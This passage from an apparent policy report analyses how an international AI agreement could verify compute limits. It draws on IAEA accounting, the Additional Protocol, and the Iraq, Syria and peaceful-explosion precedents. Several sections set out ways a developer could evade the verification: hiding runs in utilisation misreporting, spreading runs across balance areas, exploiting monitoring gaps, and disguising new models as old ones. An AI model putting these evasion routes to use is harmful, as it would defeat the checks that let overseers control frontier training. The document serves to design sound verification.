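An AI inspectorate would need two accounts, one for chips and one for the computing done on them. Chips, like fuel assemblies, can be counted as whole items, and many have serial numbers. Under the MIRI draft, states would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared building and expect no discrepancy.

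The work the chips do is more like liquid in a pipe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips do, lets others verify the records, and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. In the form of a balance:

**Computing unaccounted for = what the chips could have done − verified work − verified idle time**

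Suppose a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 16-chip example of Scher and colleagues assumes that each chip does 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, or about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. That is twice the rate used earlier for the medical company's cluster, which assumed 16-bit arithmetic. The draft counts 8-bit operations in full. At that rate, the whole site can perform about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If 1% of this is unexplained, the gap is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 31 times the draft's limit of 10^24.

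It looks even worse if the 1% is a standard deviation, as it is at the reprocessing plant. Inspectors who want a 95% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate could then detect only hidden runs of about 10^26 FLOP or more, around 100 times the limit. One hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would barely change the chance of an alarm.

The same rule determines how accurate a ledger must be. The smallest hidden run that inspectors want to detect must equal at least 3.3 standard deviations. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the standard deviation can therefore be at most 10^24 ÷ 3.3, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 0.01% of the site's annual capacity. Inspectors would have to know how long the whole site had worked to within about 50 minutes a year. The reprocessing plant would need an accuracy of 0.03% to detect the loss of one significant quantity. No large plant achieves that, and the computing ledger would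 have to be three times as accurate.

The answer depends heavily on the limit. The table below applies the calculation to the thresholds in the MIRI draft and the ControlAI and Aguirre proposals.

| Hidden run to detect (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | Time on 100,000 chips | Accuracy needed over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI reporting threshold | 1.7 minutes | 0.0001% |
| 10^23 | MIRI limit on post-training | 17 minutes | 0.001% |
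| 10^24 | MIRI ban | 2.8 hours | 0.01% |
| 10^25 | ControlAI licensing threshold | 28 hours | 0.1% |
| 10^26 | For comparison | 12 days | 1% |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's cap | 117 days | 10% |

Fairly crude accounting could be enough for an agreement with a cap of 10^27, but not for one with a cap of 10^24. Negotiators could also keep the low cap and set a higher detection goal. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because they expect models below that size to be safe with current methods, and because it leaves a margin. That cap is therefore not an exact equivalent of the significant quantity, the amount of nuclear material at which a bomb can no longer be ruled out, and nobody knows the corresponding number for superintelligence.

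Even if somebody worked out an equivalent figure for computing power, it would probably fall as training methods improved, whereas the IAEA's figure for plutonium is the same in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries. If the figure fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a detection goal of 10^26 operations would have to come down to 10^24 in a little over four years, and the accounting would have to be accurate to 0.01% instead of 1%. The accounting would therefore depend on how well the draft's restrictions on research slowed improvements in training methods.

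### Closing the computing ledger every day

An AI inspectorate could balance its accounts far more often than a plutonium plant can, because nobody has to stop the chips to take an inventory. The site can perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in one day. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would use 12% of that, so a daily balance accurate to 3.6% would expose it.

A developer could respond by spreading the hidden computation over a year, so that 10^24 FLOP would take up only 0.03% of each day's capacity. If the daily measurement errors were independent, inspectors would need a daily accuracy of about 0.2% to detect it, which is roughly what the IAEA expects of an enrichment plant over a whole accounting period. If the errors were all biased in the same direction, even slightly, they would not cancel out, and inspectors would again need an accuracy of 0.01%.

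A consistent error is easy to imagine, because chips rarely run at full speed. They spend much of their time waiting for data, and the length of the wait depends on the software. Suppose a developer tells inspectors that a job took all day because the chips worked at 40% of peak speed. If the chips really worked at 50%, they finished in about 19 hours. That leaves nearly five hours for something else, and a run of 10^24 operations needs fewer than three. An inspector who checked only the schedule would see the chips busy all day with declared work. The IAEA calls the nuclear version of this trick "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), in which a thief keeps the loss small enough to pass as measurement error.

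Accounting is much easier at smaller sites. By the same assumptions, the medical company's 1,000 chips could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. An unauthorised run of 10^24 FLOP would be about 3% of that, so a ledger accurate to 1% would be enough to detect it. This is a good reason to put exempted training in a small, separate cluster rather than in part of a large data centre.

Dividing the large site into smaller balance areas on paper would help only if something stopped chips in different areas from working on the same model. Otherwise, if inspectors created 100 areas of 1,000 chips each, a developer could take 10^22 FLOP from every area, far below what anyone could detect in any one of them, and still collect 10^24.

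### Breakout in hours

A state that diverts plutonium still has to make it into a weapon, and the IAEA's timeliness goals for detection depend on that delay. An AI developer who breaks a training limit has no such step, because the prohibited model exists as soon as training ends. Inspectors therefore have only the training time in which to detect the violation. The IAEA assumes that a violator has prepared everything beforehand. For AI, that would mean the code is ready, the data is on site and the developer has already tested the method on a smaller model.

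At the site with 100,000 chips, this leaves inspectors under three hours. The real figure is probably higher, since developers can't efficiently spread such a small run over so many chips. But even if it were ten times higher, inspectors would have little more than a day. Scheduled visits could not meet that goal, which is presumably why the draft requires continuous monitoring on site. It also allows for equipment that lets the Executive Council switch chips off remotely.

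By the same calculation, an inspectorate that wanted a month's warning of a run of 10^24 FLOP could allow about 390 chips on one network. It could allow about 128 for three months' warning and 32 for a year's. The medical company's 1,000 chips would give about 12 days' warning.

A government could also break out openly by expelling the inspectors and training the largest model it could. The other parties would notice this without any accounting, and their concern would be how long the state needed to reach a dangerous system. If that took 10^27 FLOP, the 100,000 chips would need about four months, and a million chips would need 12 days. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving the chips in place keeps breakout time short. They estimate that if states dismantled both the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the chips to preserve the economic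 benefits of existing AI, and they would let the Executive Council limit annual chip production so that breakout time does not keep shrinking.

### Chip time does not keep

Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so a state that lawfully separates it for a decade builds up a stockpile that shortens its breakout time. Iran's enriched uranium raised the same worry. Unused computing power cannot be stockpiled, since chips that sit idle for a year can do no more the next. A state's breakout time in computing therefore depends on the chips it has, regardless of how it used them before.

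If a camera fails at a plutonium store, inspectors can weigh the plutonium again, but they cannot go back and measure chip time. If the monitoring equipment failed for six hours at a 100,000-chip site, the developer could finish two runs of 10^24 operations in that time. Inspectors would have only the developer's records, and perhaps some stored checkpoints to re-run.

An AI agreement would therefore need to require chips to stop whenever monitoring stops, a kind of rule that nuclear plants mostly do without. The draft partly does this. If the technical body judges that its methods cannot provide enough assurance, the operator must switch off the hardware, and inspectors verify that it stays off. Such shutdowns would be a serious problem for a hospital's diagnostic service, which doctors may need at any hour. The hospital could make them less likely by installing two independent sets of monitors,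 as the IAEA does where re-measuring material would be difficult.

Although chip time cannot be stored, a developer can save a partly trained model and continue training it months later, so small amounts of hidden computing add up. The IAEA likewise adds up unaccounted plutonium over several accounting periods. An AI ledger would have to run for as long as the agreement did. Over ten years, detecting a total of 10^24 FLOP at the large site would require an accuracy of about 0.003% a year, even if the errors in different years were independent.

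Stolen plutonium is also a physical object that officials can find and take back, but a hidden model may already have been copied to several countries by the time anyone finds the gap in the ledger.

### Power meters

At some research reactors, the IAEA measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water to calculate how much heat the reactor has produced. If the result doesn't match the declared operation, the operator may have been making plutonium by irradiating undeclared material. An inspectorate could measure a data centre's electricity use and heat output in much the same way.

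Power meters would be good at confirming that chips are off, and would also show when a site declared half idle is drawing power at nearly full load. They would be poor at detecting a switch from declared work to hidden training, because the chips may draw about the same power for both.

Power measurements are also not precise enough to pick out a small run at a large site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, reports that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, or 150 kW on average. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw well over 100 MW, so a run like BLOOM's would add roughly a tenth of a per cent. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training. Without that false-alarm rate, inspectors could not set a threshold like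 the one for plutonium.

Combining power readings with network traffic and chip activity gives better results than power readings alone. Ansari reports that classifiers using such signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But researchers obtained that figure in cooperative conditions and have not systematically tested the classifiers against developers who disguise their work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also casts doubt on whether classification by power use would work against a well-resourced state. The 2024 report suggests that it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could record what each declared job looks like.

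A classifier that recognises training does not help inspectors check the medical company, because the company has permission to train. Inspectors need to know whether the company is training the declared model or another one, and two neural networks of similar size may produce almost the same signals.

### Limits on the network

Network limits correspond to containment because they restrict what can leave an area. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange updates to it, while chips that run a finished model mostly receive questions and send back answers. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within small groups of chips and only slow ones between groups. One suggested design has groups of 128 chips, with enough outside bandwidth for text but not for training updates.

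A single group of 128 chips would need about 91 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The limit would thus lengthen breakout time from hours to three months at a site of any size, the same as the IAEA's goal for used fuel. It would also make balance areas meaningful, since a developer could no longer easily combine computing power stolen from 100 of them. Inspectors could check the cables by eye and use ordinary seals and cameras to make sure nobody changed them. The data centre would need only small modifications, and nobody would have to read its code.

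The main threat is progress in distributed training, which lets groups of chips work together over slow connections. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research on such methods. If developers found a good enough method anyway, the groups would no longer be separate and breakout time would drop back towards hours.

Network limits would work better for an exempted system in use than for one in training. A hospital network could run its scan-reading model on small groups of chips, but the medical company's 1,000 chips need fast connections to one another to train the model. Inspectors could therefore limit only the cluster's connections to the outside, which would keep other chips from joining in but leave the company free to misuse its own.

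### Counting on the chip

The most direct measurement would be to count operations on the chip itself. Unlike counting hours, this would prevent the trick with the slow job, because inspectors could see that the chips had done more arithmetic than the declared work required. Ansari describes three ways to do it.

The cheapest way to account for computing power is to use counters that chips already have. The H100 tracks its operations, memory use and network traffic so that engineers can find faults. However, people can reach these counters through the chip's firmware, and the counters were not designed to stop an owner from falsifying them.

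Another proposal would spread thousands of tiny security circuits across each new chip. Each circuit would hold an allowance of operations that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip would stop when the allowance ran out. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. This would suit exemptions particularly well, since the technical body could issue the medical company an allowance of exactly 5 × 10^24 operations, spread over its 1,000 chips. The company could still use the allowance on the wrong model, but it could not train both the declared model and a secret one.

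The remaining design puts a separate processor beside the chip in a tamper-resistant case to check everything that goes in and out. It would be easier to protect physically but would also be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

Only the existing counters are ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure metering inside chips, and another four years before enough chips have it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a shorter estimate for the separate processor, which engineers might design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. Even on that timetable, an agreement that entered into force soon would start without the processor and would need inspectors on site.

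Ansari also argues that governments should not wait for hardware that no state can break into. Anyone with pliers can cut the IAEA's seals, which work because inspectors can see the cut. Chips could meet the same standard if tampering left evidence that inspectors would find. That standard is sensible at a plutonium store, where a broken seal starts a search and the state still needs weeks to make a bomb. At the 100,000-chip site, it works only if the evidence reaches inspectors within hours, so the devices would have to send an alarm as soon as anyone tampered with them.

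At the medical company's cluster, with 12 days' warning and a required accuracy of 1%, the standard looks achievable much sooner. Inspectors could seal the network connections, meter the power, and collect daily readings from the existing counters to compare with a few re-run jobs. A company acting alone would have trouble falsifying all of these consistently. If its government were helping, the firmware counters would be the first evidence to become unreliable, and inspectors would need the enclosed processor.

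## Searching for undeclared activity

Inspectors who account for every chip at a declared data centre still learn nothing about chips in an undeclared building. The IAEA encountered the same problem with nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1991, and most of its current methods for detecting hidden plants grew out of what it found there.

### Iraq

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the fuel for its declared research reactors. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they found all the fuel in place.

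In other buildings on the same campus, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. Their main method used huge electromagnets to separate the isotopes, a technique the United States had used in the Second World War and then dropped as wasteful. Iraq built a large plant for it at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, but did not declare it, so inspectors had no reason to go there. Foreign intelligence services also missed most of the programme. When the American air campaign began in January 1991, its list had two nuclear targets, but inspectors later found more than 20 sites that had belonged to the programme.

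Inspectors found Iraq's uranium enrichment magnets only because Iraq had lost a war and the UN Security Council had ordered it to open any site. Even then, Iraq denied everything at first. In June 1991 inspectors chased a convoy of trucks that was carrying the magnets away, and Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

Iraq had also planned to misuse the declared fuel. In 1995 its officials disclosed a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected reactor fuel between two IAEA visits and make one bomb from it. Air raids interrupted the work. The plan relied on skills from the hidden laboratories and material from the inspected reactors. An exempted AI developer could similarly train staff and test code on its permitted cluster, then use both on a secret one.

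The IAEA's agreement with Iraq covered all nuclear material in peaceful activities, declared or not. The agency therefore already had a duty to check that declarations were complete, but it had few means of doing so. It could request a special inspection at an undeclared site if it had grounds for suspicion, but North Korea refused such a request in 1993. The IAEA's staff began reviewing their methods that year. In May 1997 the agency's Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which each state may add to its existing agreement.

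### What the Protocol adds

Ordinary safeguards follow nuclear material. The Protocol also covers the research, factories and buildings that a weapons programme would need before it had any material. A state that accepts it declares:

- research on enrichment, reprocessing and the rest of the nuclear fuel cycle that the state funds, authorises or controls, even if the work involves no nuclear material
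- every building on each nuclear site, with its use and contents
- uranium mines and ore-processing plants, with their production capacity
- workshops that make specialised equipment, such as the rotors of centrifuges, and exports of that equipment
- plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years

The first set of declarations is due within 180 days. After that, the state updates most of the information once a year and reports exports every quarter, so that the IAEA can compare one state's exports with another's imports. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to describe its enrichment laboratories at Tuwaitha or lie about buildings that inspectors walked past twice a year.

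The research clause produced an early result in 2004, when South Korea disclosed in its first declarations under the Protocol that some of its scientists had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium. The amount was trivial, but South Korea should have reported the experiment at the time, and ordinary accounting had not detected it.

Inspectors check the declarations through visits called complementary access. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site where they are already working. They can look around, measure radiation and take samples. The Protocol bars the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it needs a purpose for each visit. On a nuclear site, inspectors may visit just to make sure that nothing undeclared is there. At most other places, they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve.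 States may also protect trade secrets through managed access, as chemical companies do. If the IAEA wants to take samples at a place the state has never declared and the state cannot let it in, the state has to try to meet the agency's needs at a nearby location or by other means.

### Swipes

Environmental sampling changed what inspectors can find more than any other part of the Protocol. An inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a floor, pipe or ventilation duct, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium. No plant keeps all of these particles in, because they are so small. A uranium oxide particle one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram, so a gram of such dust contains around 170 billion of them.

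The laboratory then measures the isotopes in individual particles. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, and fuel for most power stations contains 3 to 5%. If a plant has declared enrichment up to 5% and a cloth wiped on its floor carries particles enriched to 60%, the state has to explain them.

The particles also remain after attempts to clean up. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that the United States later identified as a reactor. Syria cleared the ground and put up another building. When IAEA inspectors sampled the site the following June, they still found particles of processed uranium.

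Swipe sampling works only if inspectors are already at or near the right place. Particles can also arrive on second-hand equipment, as Iran argued in 2003, so a finding can start an inquiry but not settle it. The Protocol allows sampling across whole regions, but only after the Board approves the method.

### The broader conclusion

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state under safeguards. For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, it can conclude at most that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities. If the state also has an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA may be able to draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities, which means it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

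According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a response to the IAEA's safeguards report for 2025, 75 states now have the broader conclusion. The IAEA is still evaluating another 63 that have both agreements. It also reported 75 states with the conclusion for 2024, when Morocco first received it, more than a decade after its Protocol took effect. That year, 45 states with comprehensive agreements had no Protocol in force.

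States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most routine checks. The original version, which some states still use, also suspends the requirement to submit an initial report on nuclear material. The European Union notes that the agency cannot draw any conclusion for these states.

The IAEA bases its conclusions on three streams of evidence: what the state reports, what the agency collects itself, and everything else, including news, scientific papers and tips from other governments (Krawec, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, 2026). Analysts look for contradictions among them. Software gathers open-source information, adding new items twice a day and tagging them by country, facility and likely relevance. An analyst responsible for a group of countries then confirms or discards each item. This work takes between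 five minutes and an hour a day. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026).

Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reports that the United Arab Emirates, a cooperative state, received the conclusion for a fourth year running, based on its own declarations and the IAEA's inspections and analysis. The agency can therefore reduce some routine inspection there. But a state can also lose the conclusion through no fault of its own. Ukraine has gone without it because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of its declared material, although the agency saw no sign of weapons work.

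A clean result is stronger evidence when the search was more likely to find a hidden plant. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state has one, and that a year's evaluation would notice it 70% of the time. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 1.6%. If the evaluation would notice a plant only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 4%. Nobody knows the true detection rate, because nobody can count the plants the agency has missed. The conclusion is an informed judgement, and the 63 open cases suggest that the IAEA does not draw it readily.

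### The inspection nobody has requested

On paper, the chemical regime's challenge inspection is a stronger right, because the accused state may not refuse it. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of the Executive Council's 41 members, or 31 of them, vote to stop it because they find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

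The accused government gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team lands. It may then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the perimeter, though the inspectors can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime. The delay from warning to entry can therefore reach five days.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though states have suspected violations. The United States, for example, has formally accused Russia of breaking the Convention. The OPCW recorded no challenge inspections in 2024 and continued to train staff for them.

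Diplomats and scholars have several explanations for why no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accusing state has to name a site and give its grounds, which may expose an agent or an intercepted message. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because five days were enough to clean up, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. It can also retaliate with a request of its own, and most governments have military sites that they would rather not show to inspectors. States can also use less confrontational procedures. In 2021, 45 states used the Convention's clarification procedure to question Russia about Navalny's poisoning, and Russia replied with questions for them. Each year without a request also makes the first one a bigger diplomatic event.

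A more hopeful explanation is that the threat may deter violators, because they cannot count on a blocking vote. Nobody can test this, and the threat does not seem to have deterred Syria's government much.

### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The Executive Council gave the OPCW unusual powers there, including access to sites that other parties identified, unless the Director-General thought a visit unwarranted. Syria declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026), and had given up the declared stocks by 2014.

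Inspectors soon doubted Syria's declaration. From 2014 to the end of 2024, a special OPCW team raised 26 issues with it and resolved seven. Under questioning, Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research facilities, a large number of munitions and work on six agents. At the end of 2024, the OPCW still judged that the declaration was neither accurate nor complete.

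Proof of undeclared activity in Syria came after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors visited high-priority undeclared locations in May 2026 and found dozens of bombs and rockets. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, puts the number above 70. He writes in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* that the find also included ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine, a stabiliser whose traces had already linked government forces to the Ghouta attack. He calls Syria's 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud.

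Syria's new government made the search possible. Its envoy told the Security Council that by early June it had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). France warned that the find was only beginning to show how much Assad had hidden, and Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. Armed groups might also steal any remaining stocks before inspectors reach them, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026).

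Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported in September that the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. On 24 November the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The OPCW had more than 100 suspected sites on its list when Assad fell, so Syria's 2013 declaration probably covered at most a quarter of them.

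OPCW inspectors therefore knew for about a decade, from gaps in the paperwork and traces in samples, that the declaration was false, but they could not find the weapons until a friendly government showed them where to look. That delay would be too long for an AI agreement of the kind MIRI proposes, because a state could finish many prohibited training runs during it.

### How small a data centre can hide

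Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a hidden data centre with 100,000 chips but would have difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. The table shows what clusters of different sizes could do if each chip ran at the speed used in the previous section. The power figures assume about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling.

| Hidden H100s | Power draw | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
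|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140 kW | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

A site with 100,000 chips draws as much power as a small city and needs its own substation and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. A hundred chips use less electricity than a large supermarket and would fit in a rented office with a good power supply.

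So a cluster too small to find easily could still break the draft's limit of 10^24 in about four months. Whether that would be a disaster depends on how much computing a dangerous system needs. If it needs 10^26, a hidden cluster of 100 chips poses little threat for decades, and searchers can concentrate on sites a hundred times larger. Like the computing ledger, this search would work only as long as the draft's research restrictions held.

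Scher and colleagues would locate chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Sales records look like the most promising place to start, because new chips should be easier to track from the factory than uranium is from the mine. Many countries have uranium ore, but only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and those companies depend on even fewer suppliers.

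Existing chips are a bigger problem. If manufacturers had sold 10 million H100-equivalents before the agreement and inspectors traced 99.9% of them, 10,000 would still be missing. Those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in just over a day.

### Translating the Protocol

Most of what the Additional Protocol asks for has a plausible counterpart in AI, though some counterparts are much weaker than others.

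| The Protocol covers | AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Research without nuclear material | Research on training methods | Small teams can do it on ordinary computers |
| All buildings on a nuclear site | All of an exempted developer's offices, clusters and rented computing | Companies can rent chips in other countries |
| Uranium mines and ore plants | Factories for advanced chips and their memory | Millions of chips already exist |
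| Equipment workshops and exports | Makers of chip-making machines, and sales of chips | Resale and smuggling |
| Ten-year plans | Planned data centres and power contracts | Ordinary data centres look much the same |
| Access within 2 or 24 hours | The same | A developer can erase files in minutes |

Krawec assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools against four questions: how hard each would be to build, whether it needs cooperation between states, who would want it, and how soon it could start. The paper discusses three tools at length. A public database of open-source information about AI, modelled on the agency's own, gets the highest rating because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers gets a middle rating, and inventories of the hardware in each data centre get a low one because no international body has the power to demand them.

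These ratings describe what people could do now, which differs from what would work under a treaty. A treaty would create the missing body, and a hardware inventory would then be one of the easier things to request. The database would help most with large sites, which generate planning applications, power contracts and press releases. It would probably miss a hundred chips in an office. A sudden lack of publications can still be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

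*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images and open sources as supplements to six more robust layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data moving between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Each layer should eventually give substantial assurance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

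The layers that rely on people matter most at first for finding undeclared sites. A sensor in a registered data centre cannot detect an unregistered one, and according to the paper, violators will probably be able to get around the hardware layers until much more engineering work is done. Whistleblower programmes could start almost at once, but their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person in a secret project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. Iraq's programme employed thousands, yet inspectors learned of the electromagnetic plants only after the war, from a defector.

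Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research. That makes it practical for intelligence agencies to notice when a group of them changes jobs and disappears from view. But a project that only repeated published methods on hidden chips could succeed with less skilled staff.

The six layers are also meant for larger projects than the MIRI draft addresses, those using thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running for three months could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, some 15 times the draft's limit, so the layers would not cover smaller violations even if all six worked completely.

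### Visits without an accusation

Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections among the ways to find chips, but the Convention's experience suggests that negotiators should not copy its version unchanged. In a council of two, if the United States requested an inspection in China, neither could vote under the Convention's rule, so the inspection would go ahead. The Convention's procedure is already nearly that strict, and no state has used it.

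Routine visits would probably work better than inspections that require an accusation. Under the Vienna Document, a set of military transparency rules for Europe and its neighbours, a state can inspect an area of another's territory without alleging a violation, and no state has to accept more than three such inspections a year. Governments used this right regularly for decades. An AI agreement could likewise give each party a few short-notice visits a year, which would lapse if unused. The technical body could also have its own right of access, as the IAEA has under the Protocol, so that no government would have to make an accusation.

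For exempted systems, negotiators have an easier option, because a developer that wants an exemption has a reason to accept conditions. The medical company could agree in advance to let inspectors into any of its buildings within 24 hours and to give them access to its cloud accounts. Its government could agree to the same for any data centre the company uses. A company that refused would not get the exemption. These conditions would cover a case like Tuwaitha, where the hidden work went on beside the inspected work, but not a government that hid its chips with the army.

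### What an inspector could swipe

Environmental sampling works because enrichment leaves particles that escape, last for years and reveal the process that made them. AI training leaves no trace with all three of these properties.

Heat and electricity use can be detected from outside a data centre, but only while the chips are running, and they reveal little about the work being done. Files and logs identify the work precisely, but their owner can erase them. Particles from a tiny enrichment laboratory can be as informative as those from a large plant, whereas the heat from a tiny cluster is indistinguishable from the heat of the building around it.

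The trained model itself is a better place to look for evidence. In 2020 Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues at Facebook introduced "radioactive data", a method that makes nearly invisible changes to training images, which leave a statistical mark in models trained on them. They could detect the mark even when only 1% of the images had been changed. An inspectorate could use a similar method to check exemptions. If hospitals marked the scans they lent to the medical company and the mark later turned up in an undeclared model, inspectors would know that somebody had used the scans elsewhere.

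The MIRI draft allows parties to keep models that are older than the treaty, so a violator might pass off a newly trained model as an old one. Inspectors could test whether the model was trained on text about obscure events that happened after the treaty began, or on marked passages that they had placed on public websites after that date. To avoid detection, the owner would have to find all such material and filter it out of its training data.

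Both tests require access to a model, so the comparison with uranium fails here. Dust escapes from an enrichment plant whether or not the owner wants it to, but a government can train and use a model in secret without it ever leaving the building, and then inspectors have nothing to test.

Chips can also provide evidence of undeclared activity. If 5% of chips failed each year, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would need 50 replacements annually, and a repair shop might notice a serial number that appears on no register. New chips could also keep a lifetime count of their operations in memory that nobody can reset. An inspector who found such a chip years later could compare the count with the chip's declared work, much as a laboratory compares a particle's enrichment with the level a plant declared. A count far above the declared work would reveal undeclared computation, but not its purpose.

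## Exemptions that became loopholes or disputes

Iraq and Syria hid the work that broke their treaties. Other governments have acted openly and claimed that an exemption covered what they did. In those cases the facts were often fairly clear, and the dispute was over whether the exemption applied. The exemptions for peaceful nuclear explosions, submarine reactors and chemicals used by police caused the most trouble.

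### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosives. An American test in 1962 blew a crater about 390 metres wide in the Nevada desert. The Soviet Union set off more than 120 peaceful explosions between 1965 and 1988, some to map deep rock and a few to shut off burning gas wells.

States that gave up nuclear weapons under the NPT did not want to give up peaceful nuclear explosions as well. But an explosive that can dig a harbour can also be used as a weapon, so Article II bars these states from acquiring "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" for any purpose. Article V instead lets them order peaceful explosions from states with nuclear weapons, which would carry them out under international observation and charge nothing for the research behind the devices. No state without nuclear weapons ever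 bought such an explosion.

India did not join the NPT, so it was bound only by its promises to suppliers. Canada had provided a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, both on condition of peaceful use. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert. The government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its promises. Canada, which had warned India in 1971 that it would not accept such an explosion as a peaceful use, cut off nuclear cooperation. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the work, said that the device had been a bomb.

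The supply agreements failed because they banned non-peaceful uses but let India decide which uses were peaceful. Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have prevented this, had India joined, because it bans nuclear explosive devices whatever their purpose.

Governments closed the category in stages:

- In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons, the same as their limit on weapons tests. Otherwise either could have tested a larger weapon and called it an excavation.
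- In 1978 the main exporters of nuclear technology published guidelines that require a buyer to rule out any nuclear explosive device, peaceful or not.
- In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which had both claimed a right to peaceful explosions, gave it up in a joint agreement. Their stated reason was that nobody could tell a peaceful device from a military one.
- In 1996 negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion. China had wanted an exception for peaceful ones and settled for a clause that lets a future conference reconsider the question.

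In 2000 the NPT's members agreed to interpret Article V, which covers peaceful nuclear explosions, in light of the test ban treaty, although that treaty has never entered into force. By then few governments wanted such explosions, because they left radioactive contamination and engineers had cheaper ways to dig.

### Fuel for submarines

The exemption for naval reactors is much harder to close because several governments want it. Safeguards under the IAEA's model agreement of 1972 cover only peaceful activities. Powering a warship is not one, but the NPT does not prohibit it, because the treaty's ban covers only weapons and other explosives. Some European states, including Italy, were interested in nuclear-powered ships when diplomats wrote the model, and paragraph 14 allows for them. A state may take material out of safeguards for a military use that the NPT does not ban, if it does three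 things:

1. It assures the IAEA that the use breaks no earlier promise and that none of the material will go into explosives while safeguards are off.
2. It agrees an arrangement with the IAEA on when safeguards stop and when they start again.
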